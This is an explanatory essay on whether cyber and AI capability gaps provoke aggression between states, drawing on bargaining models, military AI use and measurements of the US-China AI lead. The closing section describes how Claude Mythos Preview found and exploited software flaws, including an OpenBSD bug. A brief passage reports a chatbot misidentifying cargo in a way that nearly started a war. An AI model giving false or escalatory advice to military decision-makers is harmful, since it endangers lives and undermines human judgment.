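# Large Gaps in Cyber and AI Capability as a Cause of Aggression Between States

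## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Political scientists have long asked whether a large difference in power between two states makes fighting between them more or less likely. The question now also applies to cyber operations and artificial intelligence (AI). A few states, above all the United States and China, have capabilities in these fields that most others lack, and some analysts worry that such a lead encourages the stronger state to attack. Leaders who expect to win almost any contest quickly and with few losses have less reason to hold back from war, sabotage or threats. Weaker states may see the lead growing and strike before it grows further.

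The worry about the stronger state concerns a chain of cause and effect. One state puts more money, chips and skilled people into cyber units and AI than a rival does. This produces a capability gap, a difference in what the two states can do with cyber tools or AI, not in what they spend. The gap leads the stronger state's leaders to expect an easy victory, and that expectation leads them to commit aggression, which means starting a war, striking or sabotaging another state, or coercing it by threat.

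Some powerful people talk as if they accept at least the middle of this chain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though Trump was not speaking of war in particular. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Alex Karp has argued that a system which cuts the time between detecting a target and destroying it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Karp heads Palantir, which sells such systems and is the main contractor for the US military's AI targeting software.

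### Cyber operations

In a cyber operation, one party uses computer networks to reach another party's computers or the things those computers control. The US Department of Defense's definition of cyberspace includes the internet, telecommunications networks, computer systems and "embedded processors and controllers", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023). Those controllers are the small computers inside pumps, turbines and weapons, so an intrusion can cause physical damage.

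Operators first find a way in, such as a stolen password, an old flaw that nobody has repaired, or a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it). They then move from machine to machine until they reach the ones they want, while trying to stay hidden. For espionage they copy data, and for disruption they erase data, block a service or make machinery malfunction. They may also only maintain their access for months or years, so that their government can disrupt the system in a future crisis.

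Until then, all of this looks much the same to the defender. A power company that finds a foreign intruder in its network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing for sabotage. Intruders may also go undetected, and Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

Cyber capability is hard to count because much of it consists of people, knowledge of software flaws, and access that a single update can close. The organisation behind it is easier to see. The United States began building its Cyber Mission Force in 2012, and the force had 133 teams by 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, the same officer leads US Cyber Command, whose work includes attack, and the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence.

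### Military AI

The most prominent military AI system is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with the video coming from drones. The software combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data into one picture, suggests targets and offers commanders ways to strike them. By September 2026, more than 100,000 US personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

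The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. During planning, Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a source who told the Washington Post that planning that had taken weeks now happened almost in real time. The attackers struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

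Such a pace leaves people little time to check anything. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calculates that the opening weeks' average of some 500 targets a day gives the person who approves the strikes just under three minutes for each. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry, but Arquilla traces the error to data from before the school opened, which nobody compared with recent satellite images.

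Once somebody launches them, autonomous weapons select and hit targets without further human approval. Russia has reportedly used a fully autonomous drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to Digi24's *Cine câștigă în domeniul IA, câștigă totul*. Armies more often use AI to make cheap weapons accurate enough to matter in large numbers. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls this "precise mass" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*.

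AI also affects cyber operations, because models that read program code can find flaws that intruders could exploit or defenders could repair first. Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, expect AI to make military networks more resilient in the long term, but think attackers will always have some ability to penetrate them. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* lists their findings.

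The largest claims are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be more capable than today's systems. It would match people across most intellectual tasks and might help build its own successors. Some writers think the first state to have AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist that state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds to this definition the condition that the state must be able to sustain its position indefinitely.

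### War, coercion and acts short of war

A state can use cyber and AI tools for different kinds of aggression. War is open, sustained fighting between armed forces. Coercion means getting another state to act by threatening harm, and it works best when the state making the threat never has to carry it out. States also commit many hostile acts short of war, such as wrecking a laboratory, killing a scientist or shutting down a pipeline through its computers. These acts do real damage, but governments often choose not to treat them as the start of a war.

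An older Congressional Research Service brief found no clear criteria for deciding when a cyberattack amounts to an armed attack. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller of RAND writes that a state trying to stop a rival's AI programme could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, threats or psychological warfare. Threats of retaliation do little to deter the covert methods if the attacker expects to stay unidentified, but an attack small enough to hide may not achieve much. A cyber lead could therefore make sabotage more common without much changing the risk of war, so evidence about sabotage is poor evidence about war.

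### Where the chain can break

Turning resources into capability takes time, because new ideas have to get through procurement and production before an army can use them. Mueller assumes that more than a few years would pass between the arrival of AGI and its wide use in militaries and economies. Rivals can copy or steal the technology in the meantime. Mueller suggests that China might even prefer to be a "fast follower" and let American firms do the pioneering. A state's lead can also depend on whether it is attacking or defending. Harding (2025), in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, ranks the United States among the most effective cyber attackers in the world but finds its domestic defences weak and a huge number of systems open to attack.

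A real gap may not make anyone confident, either. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but they have no comparable way to count AI, and their tests are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues infer that two states might go to war, each believing its chances were good. This complicates the claim that gaps cause aggression, because leaders act on what they believe. They can expect an easy victory when no gap exists, and a gap they don't notice won't embolden them. Michael O'Hanlon, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, warns that aggressors have often based theories of easy victory on new technology.

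Many states could defeat a neighbour but have no wish to, so expecting to win does not by itself lead a state to attack. Mueller argues that two things must happen before AI competition produces more conflict. It must give leaders a motive for force, such as insecurity, hubris or a feeling of invincibility. Deterrence must then fail, meaning that leaders decide force is a good idea despite the consequences they foresee. Nuclear weapons strongly influence that decision. James Fearon, in the same volume, argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions and the rival could respond with decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons.

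Leaders who do attack may find they expected too much. One month into the Iran war, 13,000 targets had been struck. In late November, almost nine months in, Iran was still hitting US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If Feldstein is right, the war is an example of misplaced confidence in AI. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the decision to attack, since the United States was far stronger than Iran long before it had Maven.

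### Temptation and fear

In the chain as stated, the danger comes from the stronger side, whose leaders see an opportunity. The weaker side's leaders may also attack, because they expect their position to get worse. Attacking now to avoid being weaker later is called preventive war, whereas pre-emptive war is a response to an attack that leaders believe is imminent.

This kind of fear can arise before a large gap exists. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an initial lead in AI could speed up work on better AI and so quickly shift the balance of power. A government that believes this has a reason to act while the lead is small. Mueller recalls that Japan's leaders launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the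 race to AGI.

An action that weakens one of these motives may strengthen the other. A government tempted by a rival's weakness holds back when the rival looks strong, whereas one that fears its rival holds back when it believes the rival will leave it alone. A display of new AI weapons might therefore deter an opportunist but alarm a state that was already afraid. A single government can also have both motives. Mueller notes that a state which had already built AGI might attack its competitors preventively to keep its lead.

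### Six pathways from AI to war

Burdette and Mueller, with their RAND colleagues Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, put both motives into a longer list in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in July 2025. Three of the six pathways, as RAND summarises them, concern gaps:

- **New opportunities for aggression.** Military or economic advantages from AI could convince leaders that they can now take what they could not take before.
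- **Preventive war.** Leaders who fear that a rival is about to gain such advantages might attack to stop it.
- **Lower costs.** If AI reduces the human and material costs of war, leaders may see less standing in the way of aggression.

The cost pathway is the least connected to gaps, because cheap drones lower the cost of fighting for everyone who has them. They create a gap only where just one side has them. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, uses a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, cutting the economic costs or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain.

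The remaining pathways could lead to war even between equally capable states. Governments might respond to economic and social upheaval from AI by turning public anger against a foreign enemy. Military systems might take actions that nobody intended. AI advisers might give leaders false or very hawkish advice. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a similar incident in spring 2026, when the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war".

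Burdette and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. They argue that leaders tend to manage crises and avoid escalating them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises limit the risk further. The argument is most persuasive for two nuclear powers. It is much less persuasive for a state without nuclear weapons that faces a far stronger one, as Iran did about seven months after the article appeared, and it mostly does not cover sabotage and coercion. Other researchers are less sure even about the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats it as "genuinely open" whether an accelerating AI arms race makes war between them more likely, and argues that more frequent and intense smaller conflicts probably would make it more likely.

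### Parity or preponderance

The disagreement predates AI. One school holds that parity, roughly equal power between two states, keeps the peace because neither can count on winning and both have reason to be careful. On this view, a large lead in cyber or AI capability is dangerous in itself. The opposing school holds that preponderance, a large superiority of one state over the other, keeps the peace because the weaker state does not dare attack and the stronger one can usually get what it wants without fighting. War then becomes most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up in power. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski made an influential version of this argument in the 1950s, and researchers have since tested both views using statistics on equal and unequal pairs of states. AI makes both views harder to apply because governments that cannot measure one another's AI power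 may not know whether parity or preponderance exists between them.

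## Why near-certain victory need not lead to war

The parity and preponderance schools both look for the cause of war in the balance of power, and say less about the deal that two governments could make without fighting. Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so a state that is sure to win would do better to be given what it could conquer. The weaker state expects to lose, so it has good reason to agree. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) turned this observation into a simple model that many political scientists have since adopted. He asks what stops two governments from finding a settlement that each prefers to war, if both know the losses that war would bring.

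### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and each side suffers losses worth 10 whoever wins. If they are equally strong, A wins half the time, so war is worth 50 minus 10, or 40, to A on average. A therefore prefers any peaceful share above 40. War is also worth 40 to B, so B prefers any peaceful division that gives A less than 60. Both sides are better off with a peaceful division if A gets between 40 and 60, which is called the bargaining range.

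Now suppose that A becomes strong enough to win 95% of the time. War is worth 85 to A (95 minus 10), so A rejects anything less. War is worth −5 to B (5 minus 10), so B would rather hand over the whole territory than fight. The range of deals that both would accept now runs from 85 to 100 for A, which is much more favourable to A but still leaves room for a settlement.

In Fearon's model, p is A's chance of winning, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the stake. War is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B, so both sides prefer a settlement that gives A any share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, which the sides save by not fighting, and it doesn't depend on p except at extreme odds. When A is almost certain to win, the range is narrower because B cannot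 give up more than the whole stake. Even if A were certain to win, with costs of 10 percent of the stake, both sides would prefer any settlement that gave A between 90 and 100 percent.

| A's chance of winning | Least that A accepts | Most that B gives up | Extra share A needs if it now holds 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 60 | none |
| 60% | 50 | 70 | none |
| 70% | 60 | 80 | 10 |
| 90% | 80 | 100 | 30 |
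| 95% | 85 | 100 | 35 |

In this model, each side weighs its expected losses from war against how much it values the stake. If two states expect the same number of casualties, those casualties weigh less for the one that cares more about the territory. A weak state fighting for its independence can therefore be much harder to intimidate than one would expect from its army.

### Demands come before war

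Suppose A and B split the territory equally when they were equally strong. Neither wanted to fight then, because each held 50 and war was worth only 40. Once A's chance of winning rises to 95%, A gains 35 by going to war unless B gives it at least that much more. A capability gap therefore first affects what the stronger state demands. A small gap may have no effect, because war is worth no more to A than the half it already has until its chance of winning passes 60%.

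In the simplest version of Fearon's model, A makes a demand that B must either accept or fight over, and each side knows the other's strength and costs of fighting. A then demands the most that B will give up without a fight. If A has a 95% chance of winning, this is the whole territory, and B gives it up. There is no war, but A has taken the territory by threat, which is also aggression. Superiority alone gives A a reason to threaten B, but war follows only if something also keeps B from conceding enough.

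### Power and benefits out of line

The existing division matters as much as the odds of winning. If A already held 90 when it pulled ahead, it would gain nothing by fighting for the rest. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models this with two states that exchange offers until they agree or one of them attacks. In the model, a state is "dissatisfied" if it prefers fighting to the existing division. If the two states agree on the odds and neither likes to gamble, at most one of them can be dissatisfied, because a costly war cannot leave both better off on average.

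If each state knows the other's cost of fighting, the satisfied state, B, offers the dissatisfied state, A, just enough to prevent an attack. War becomes possible when they do not know these costs. In Powell's main example, each thinks the other's cost could be anything from zero to the full value of the stake, with every value equally likely. Suppose the territory is worth 100, B holds half of it, B's cost of fighting is 50, and A has a 95% chance of winning. B's best choice is to raise A's share from 50 to 70. A would still gain by attacking if its cost were below 25, so B accepts a 25% risk of war. B could remove that risk by offering 95, but it would be worse off on average.

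Powell averages over the possible costs of war to get the probability that war occurs. If p is A's chance of winning and q is its existing share, that probability is |p − q| − |p − q|² when p and q differ by up to one half, and one quarter when they differ by more. It is zero when power and benefits match, 9% when they differ by a tenth, and almost 25% when A has 95% of the power and half the territory. The ceiling of one quarter comes from the particular costs Powell assumed, but his central finding that the risk is lowest when each state's share reflects what it could expect to win by force holds more widely.

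In Powell's model, parity is safe when benefits are also equal, and preponderance is safe when the stronger state already has most of what it wants, so neither of the older schools is right. Equal power with benefits divided 95 to 5 is as dangerous as power divided 95 to 5 with equal benefits. Powell thinks this may explain why statistical studies disagree. Some found that equal pairs of states were more peaceful, some that unequal pairs were, and others found no relationship, but they generally did not control for how satisfied the states were with what they had. He admits that nobody has a good way to measure that satisfaction.

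In Powell's model, a lead in AI creates little mismatch between power and benefits if the state that has it already gets its way in most disputes, but a large one if that state thinks the existing borders or rules are unfair. The model holds power fixed, so it leaves out preventive war.

In bargaining models, whether a bigger gap in power makes war more likely also depends on how the dispute unfolds. Powell notes that an earlier paper by Fearon found that the distribution of power had no effect on the probability of war. In Fearon's model, one state seizes what it wants, and the other must accept the loss or fight. A stronger state seizes more, which gives its victim more reason to resist, but the victim is also weaker, which gives it less reason, and the two effects cancel out.

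### What each side does not know

A stronger state usually has to guess how much its rival will give up to avoid war. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and A has a 95% chance of winning a war but does not know whether B's cost of fighting is 10 or only 2. B would give up everything if its cost is 10, but at most 97 if its cost is 2. A can demand 97 and be sure of getting it, or demand all 100 and risk a war that is worth 85 to A after its costs. On average, A does better by demanding everything if it thinks there is less than a one in five chance that B's cost is 2. Sometimes A will guess wrong and cause a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid, even though it chose sensibly given what it knew.

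Power can make this gamble more attractive. Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that stronger states make larger and riskier demands, partly because they expect to suffer less if the other side resists. In the example, if A's cost of fighting fell from 10 to 1, A would demand everything even if it thought the chance of resistance was as high as one in two. Sechser also concludes that threats should succeed more often against targets that the threatening state believes to be resolute, because that state demands less of them.

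B could try to convince A that it would fight hard. But B would say the same thing even if it had much to lose from war, so A learns nothing from it. Before the First World War, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German Secretary of State had already cabled that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Governments can make their warnings more believable by mobilising troops or staking their reputations in public, but Fearon points out that such signals work partly because they create a real risk of war.

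The two sides may also disagree about their chances of winning. If A puts its own chance at 95%, it insists on at least 85. B will concede this if it agrees that it has only a 5% chance. But if B thinks its chance is above 25%, it expects more than 15 from fighting, and no division can satisfy both. In general, the range of divisions both sides would accept disappears when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100% plus the combined costs of war, or 120% here.

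Russia and Japan were in this position in 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win a war, and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. Better intelligence had given the Japanese a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and they also knew how much their own army had improved. They could not use this knowledge in the negotiations because the Russians would not have believed a mere claim, and proving it would have revealed how Japan planned to win.

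Governments with cyber weapons face the same difficulty more acutely. If a state proves that it has access to a rival's power grid, the rival can look for the intrusion and close it, so proving the advantage can destroy it. Parts of an AI lead are hard to prove because they are hard to observe. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms that run inside it, although well-placed spies could fill in much of the picture. A weaker state that underestimates its rival may therefore resist a demand it would otherwise have accepted.

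Secrecy may not be the main source of such disagreements. If it were, leaders should lower their estimates of their own chances when a rival refuses to back down, because the refusal suggests the rival knows something they do not. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. He suspects that leaders often disagree about military power because it is too complicated to judge well, and their optimism can also have other causes.

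Uncertainty is also far more common than war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, knowing the size of a capability gap might help estimate how often wars will occur, but would never let us identify which dispute will lead to one.

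### Stakes that are hard to divide

The bargaining range is of little use if every possible settlement lies outside it. In the example, A accepts nothing below 85, so if the dispute could end only in an even split or B's complete surrender, surrender would be the only peaceful outcome. If B's cost were 2 instead of 10, B would refuse to surrender, and there would be no deal.

Fearon accepts that states could go to war over something they cannot divide, but doubts that this explains many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, and a state can trade one for another or pay for what it cannot share, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. The dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince should take the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates could have taken turns, but custom and domestic politics ruled that out. Fearon suggests that a throne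 is no harder to share than many other things, but that politics can make compromise unthinkable.

Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the stake really is indivisible, because the two sides can agree to a lottery. If the draw gave A a 90% chance of the whole territory, A could expect 90 instead of the 85 it expects from war, and B could expect 10 instead of −5. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the territory. The obstacle would then be that nobody can enforce the agreement, which is a more common problem than indivisibility.

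### Fear of the next demand

A weaker state may refuse a tolerable demand because it expects another one to follow. In the autumn of 1939, to protect Leningrad from a possible German attack, Stalin demanded that Finland give up islands in the Gulf of Finland, move its border and allow a Soviet naval base at Hanko. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked whether the Finns would give up one island or another. The Finns refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded.

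Both sides would have been better off with a deal close to Stalin's original demands. But the Finns feared that he would use any concession to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states, and he had no way to bind himself not to. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger.

The land made the problem worse, because whoever holds a strategic position has a better chance of winning the next war. Fearon finds that this can cause war only if the smallest practical concession produces a sudden jump in the odds of winning. If states can hand over land bit by bit, they can keep adjusting the deal instead of fighting. In a dispute over AI, a demand that the weaker state surrender its advanced chips or open its networks to inspection would resemble the demand for the Finnish islands more than a demand for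 an ordinary strip of border.

Concessions can also invite new demands just by revealing weakness. Sechser models this with a possible second dispute. Suppose that the first dispute is over something worth 100, that A has an 80% chance of winning a war, and that B would lose 10 from the fighting itself, whoever won. In a single dispute, B would give up as much as 90. But A does not know how much B would lose from fighting and thinks it might be only 2. If B expects a later dispute worth half as much, it refuses any demand above 86, because fighting now can convince A that B's losses are the smaller figure, which would lead A to demand less next time.

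This motive weakens when the odds are extreme. If its opponent had a 95% chance of winning, fighting would leave the same B 5 worse off than giving up everything, and the reputation it earned would reduce its later losses by only 1.5. So a fear of looking weak explains resistance to a strong opponent better than resistance to an overwhelming one. To fight an overwhelming opponent, B needs another reason. It may value the stake very highly, misjudge the odds, or face a demand that it could not survive granting. *Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes some failures of American coercion to such demands.

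Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a strong state that understood its target's fears could ask for less or offer payment, to make up for the damage that giving in does to the target's reputation. On his account, strong states often fail to do this because their strength makes them more likely to underestimate that damage. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion requires both a believable threat of punishment if the target refuses and a believable promise of restraint if it complies. A capability gap makes the threat more believable, but it does not strengthen the promise and may weaken it.

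The most advanced AI could make the promise worthless. Delaney expects that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, and could then break its earlier treaties without being punished. How serious this problem is depends entirely on whether such an advantage is possible. One reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was under 10%.

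Resisting is not always the best way to protect a reputation. Treisman (2004) compares the British Empire, which apparently slowed its decline by conceding selectively, with Habsburg Spain, which hastened its own by fighting to preserve its reputation regardless of the losses. He concludes that appeasement often seems to work better than fighting to show resolve. Finland's refusal was understandable, but other weak states in its position might reasonably concede.

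### How often strong states' threats fail

Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. It excludes threats made during a war. It counts a threat as a success only if the target fully met the challenger's main demands. By that standard, 87 threats succeeded, or 41%.

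| Threatening state | Threats | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

Stronger states thus got their way less often, which is consistent with Sechser's argument. But these are raw comparisons, and Sechser says they are no substitute for an analysis that accounts for other factors. Strong states may fail more often because they demand more. Weak states may also make threats only when they have a special reason to expect success, which would raise their success rate.

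The strongest states may also get many concessions without making an explicit threat, and those successes would be missing from the data. Sechser thinks this is a smaller problem for demands than for deterrence, because it is hard to hint at a specific action that the target should take. An article on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva objects that his results implausibly make military weakness "a key asset in coercive diplomacy". The objection is fair if one reads the results as the effect of power alone, but they better support the weaker conclusion that superiority does not reliably make other states give in.

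A failed threat does not always lead to war, because some challengers back down. It also does not mean that the challenger has been defeated. In 1990 Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out. If a stronger state is willing to carry out its threats, coercion can turn into war when the target refuses.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

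The example assumes that both states are neutral about risk, meaning that they care only about what they receive on average. If they dislike risk, the range widens, because they prefer a safe settlement to a gamble with the same average result. A leader who enjoys risk can eliminate the range. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception. The assumption is less safe for the weaker side. Its leaders must choose between a certain loss and a small chance of keeping everything, and Sechser cites some psychological research suggesting that loss aversion makes people resist such demands.

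The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although a settlement that is good for a country may ruin the leader who signs it. Fearon notes that nationalism has made it much harder for leaders to trade territory than it was for princes in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In 23 of Sechser's 210 cases, the threatening state demanded a change of leaders or regime. A ruler who would lose office by complying may choose a hopeless war even if the population would be better off avoiding it.

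Leaders also decide on wars whose costs fall on other people. If A's leader bore none of the cost, war would be worth 95 to that leader instead of 85. The range would shrink to between 95 and 100, so B could still prevent a war, but only by giving up nearly everything. If the leader also gained something personal from the fighting, such as popularity or a firmer hold on power, the range could disappear. A leader who bore the full cost of 10 but gained more than 15 from the war itself would prefer war even to B's complete surrender. Fearon considers such motives very important in practice and leaves them out only to see whether war could happen without them.

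Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists the cost of peace as another reason rational states might fight, alongside poor information, unenforceable promises and indivisible stakes. Two equally strong states in the example save 20 between them by not fighting. If guarding against each other cost them more than that, and a war would end the need for it, no division of the territory would leave both better off than war. This could matter between cyber rivals, which have to keep searching their networks for intruders even when they have no open quarrel. But it would lead to war only if victory ended the intrusions, and a defeated state may still have people who can break into computers.

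## How large the cyber and AI gaps are and how long they last

In the bargaining examples, A's chance of winning rises and stays higher, but a lead in cyber operations or AI can be brief. In April 2026 an American company had an AI model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. By August anyone could download a Chinese model that could do part of the same work. Such a lead can tempt a government only if it knows about the lead, controls it and can act before rivals catch up.

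### Measuring a gap

Computing power is fairly easy to count because AI chips appear in customs and factory records, which the research group Epoch AI uses to estimate where the chips went. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, Epoch AI found that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, while China received less than 10%. The American share rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026.

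*China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. In it, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts the American share of global computing capacity at 46% and the Chinese share at 21%. The two estimates probably count different things. In Epoch's data, China has 18% of AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which counts chips by owner, gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the computing power at the end of 2025. Depending on the count, the United States has about twice as much computing power as China or more than seven times as much.

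Computing power is also more a measure of spending than of capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable at a given time, use less than half of it. A chip used to recommend videos adds nothing to a state's military power unless someone reassigns it.

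Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring capability. Testers usually express the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the leader first reached a new model's score. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag the best closed models by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. The lag may be shorter on public tests because developers trained their models on the questions or tuned them for that kind of question.

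A lag in months also doesn't show how much the models' abilities differ. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a rival seven months behind can complete tasks about a third as long as the leader can. If the doubling time fell to three months, a rival with the same lag could complete tasks a fifth as long.

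The size of a state's cyber force is a poor guide to its skill, and AI now lets less skilled people do work that once needed experts. Stocks of zero-days are even harder to measure, because governments keep them secret and cannot tell which of their own a rival has also found.

Some institutes combine many measures into rankings of national cyber power. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, assessed 15 states in 2021 and put the United States alone in the top tier and China in the second. Harvard's Belfer Center scored 30 states in 2022 on their capabilities and their intention to use them. Such rankings rely mainly on public evidence, so a state that hides its operations well may rank too low. The 2021 and 2022 assessments appeared before language models could do much hacking.

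### The position in late 2026

American companies make the most capable models, and Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the most capable models by an average of four months since January 2026. The software organisation Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

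The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tends to find longer lags. It tested DeepSeek V4 in April and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, was roughly as capable overall as an OpenAI model released the previous December.

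The shortest recent estimate of the lag is 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose figures appear in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, measured it on the day in November when the model's parameters became public, which is when a lag is shortest. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, and Anthropic had released a better model, Claude Fable 5.2.

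The largest gaps are between these two countries and all other states. India has about 1.6% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Indian news site ABP Live, and Epoch AI calls the role of Germany, Japan and France in large AI chip clusters marginal.

Middle powers have ways to compensate. They can download Chinese models, pay for American ones and buy hacking tools. More than half of the world's states have bought such tools, according to iPress' *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту*. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers are stronger when they work together. A few also control things that the leaders need. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But a middle power that rents its best models from abroad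 can lose them in a dispute with the supplier, when it would need them most.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains that the model's ability to hack came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, without specific training. Any company that makes similar improvements may therefore get it too.

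The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered out the trivial reports.

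One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can report which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible, but not its beginning. An attacker could choose a beginning so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD then treated one number as both below the gap and above everything received, so it deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

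An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, or exploit. In an experiment with known Firefox flaws, Anthropic's previous best model produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Mythos also wrote an exploit that gave full control of a FreeBSD file server to anyone who could reach it over the network. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning. However, AISI found that Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

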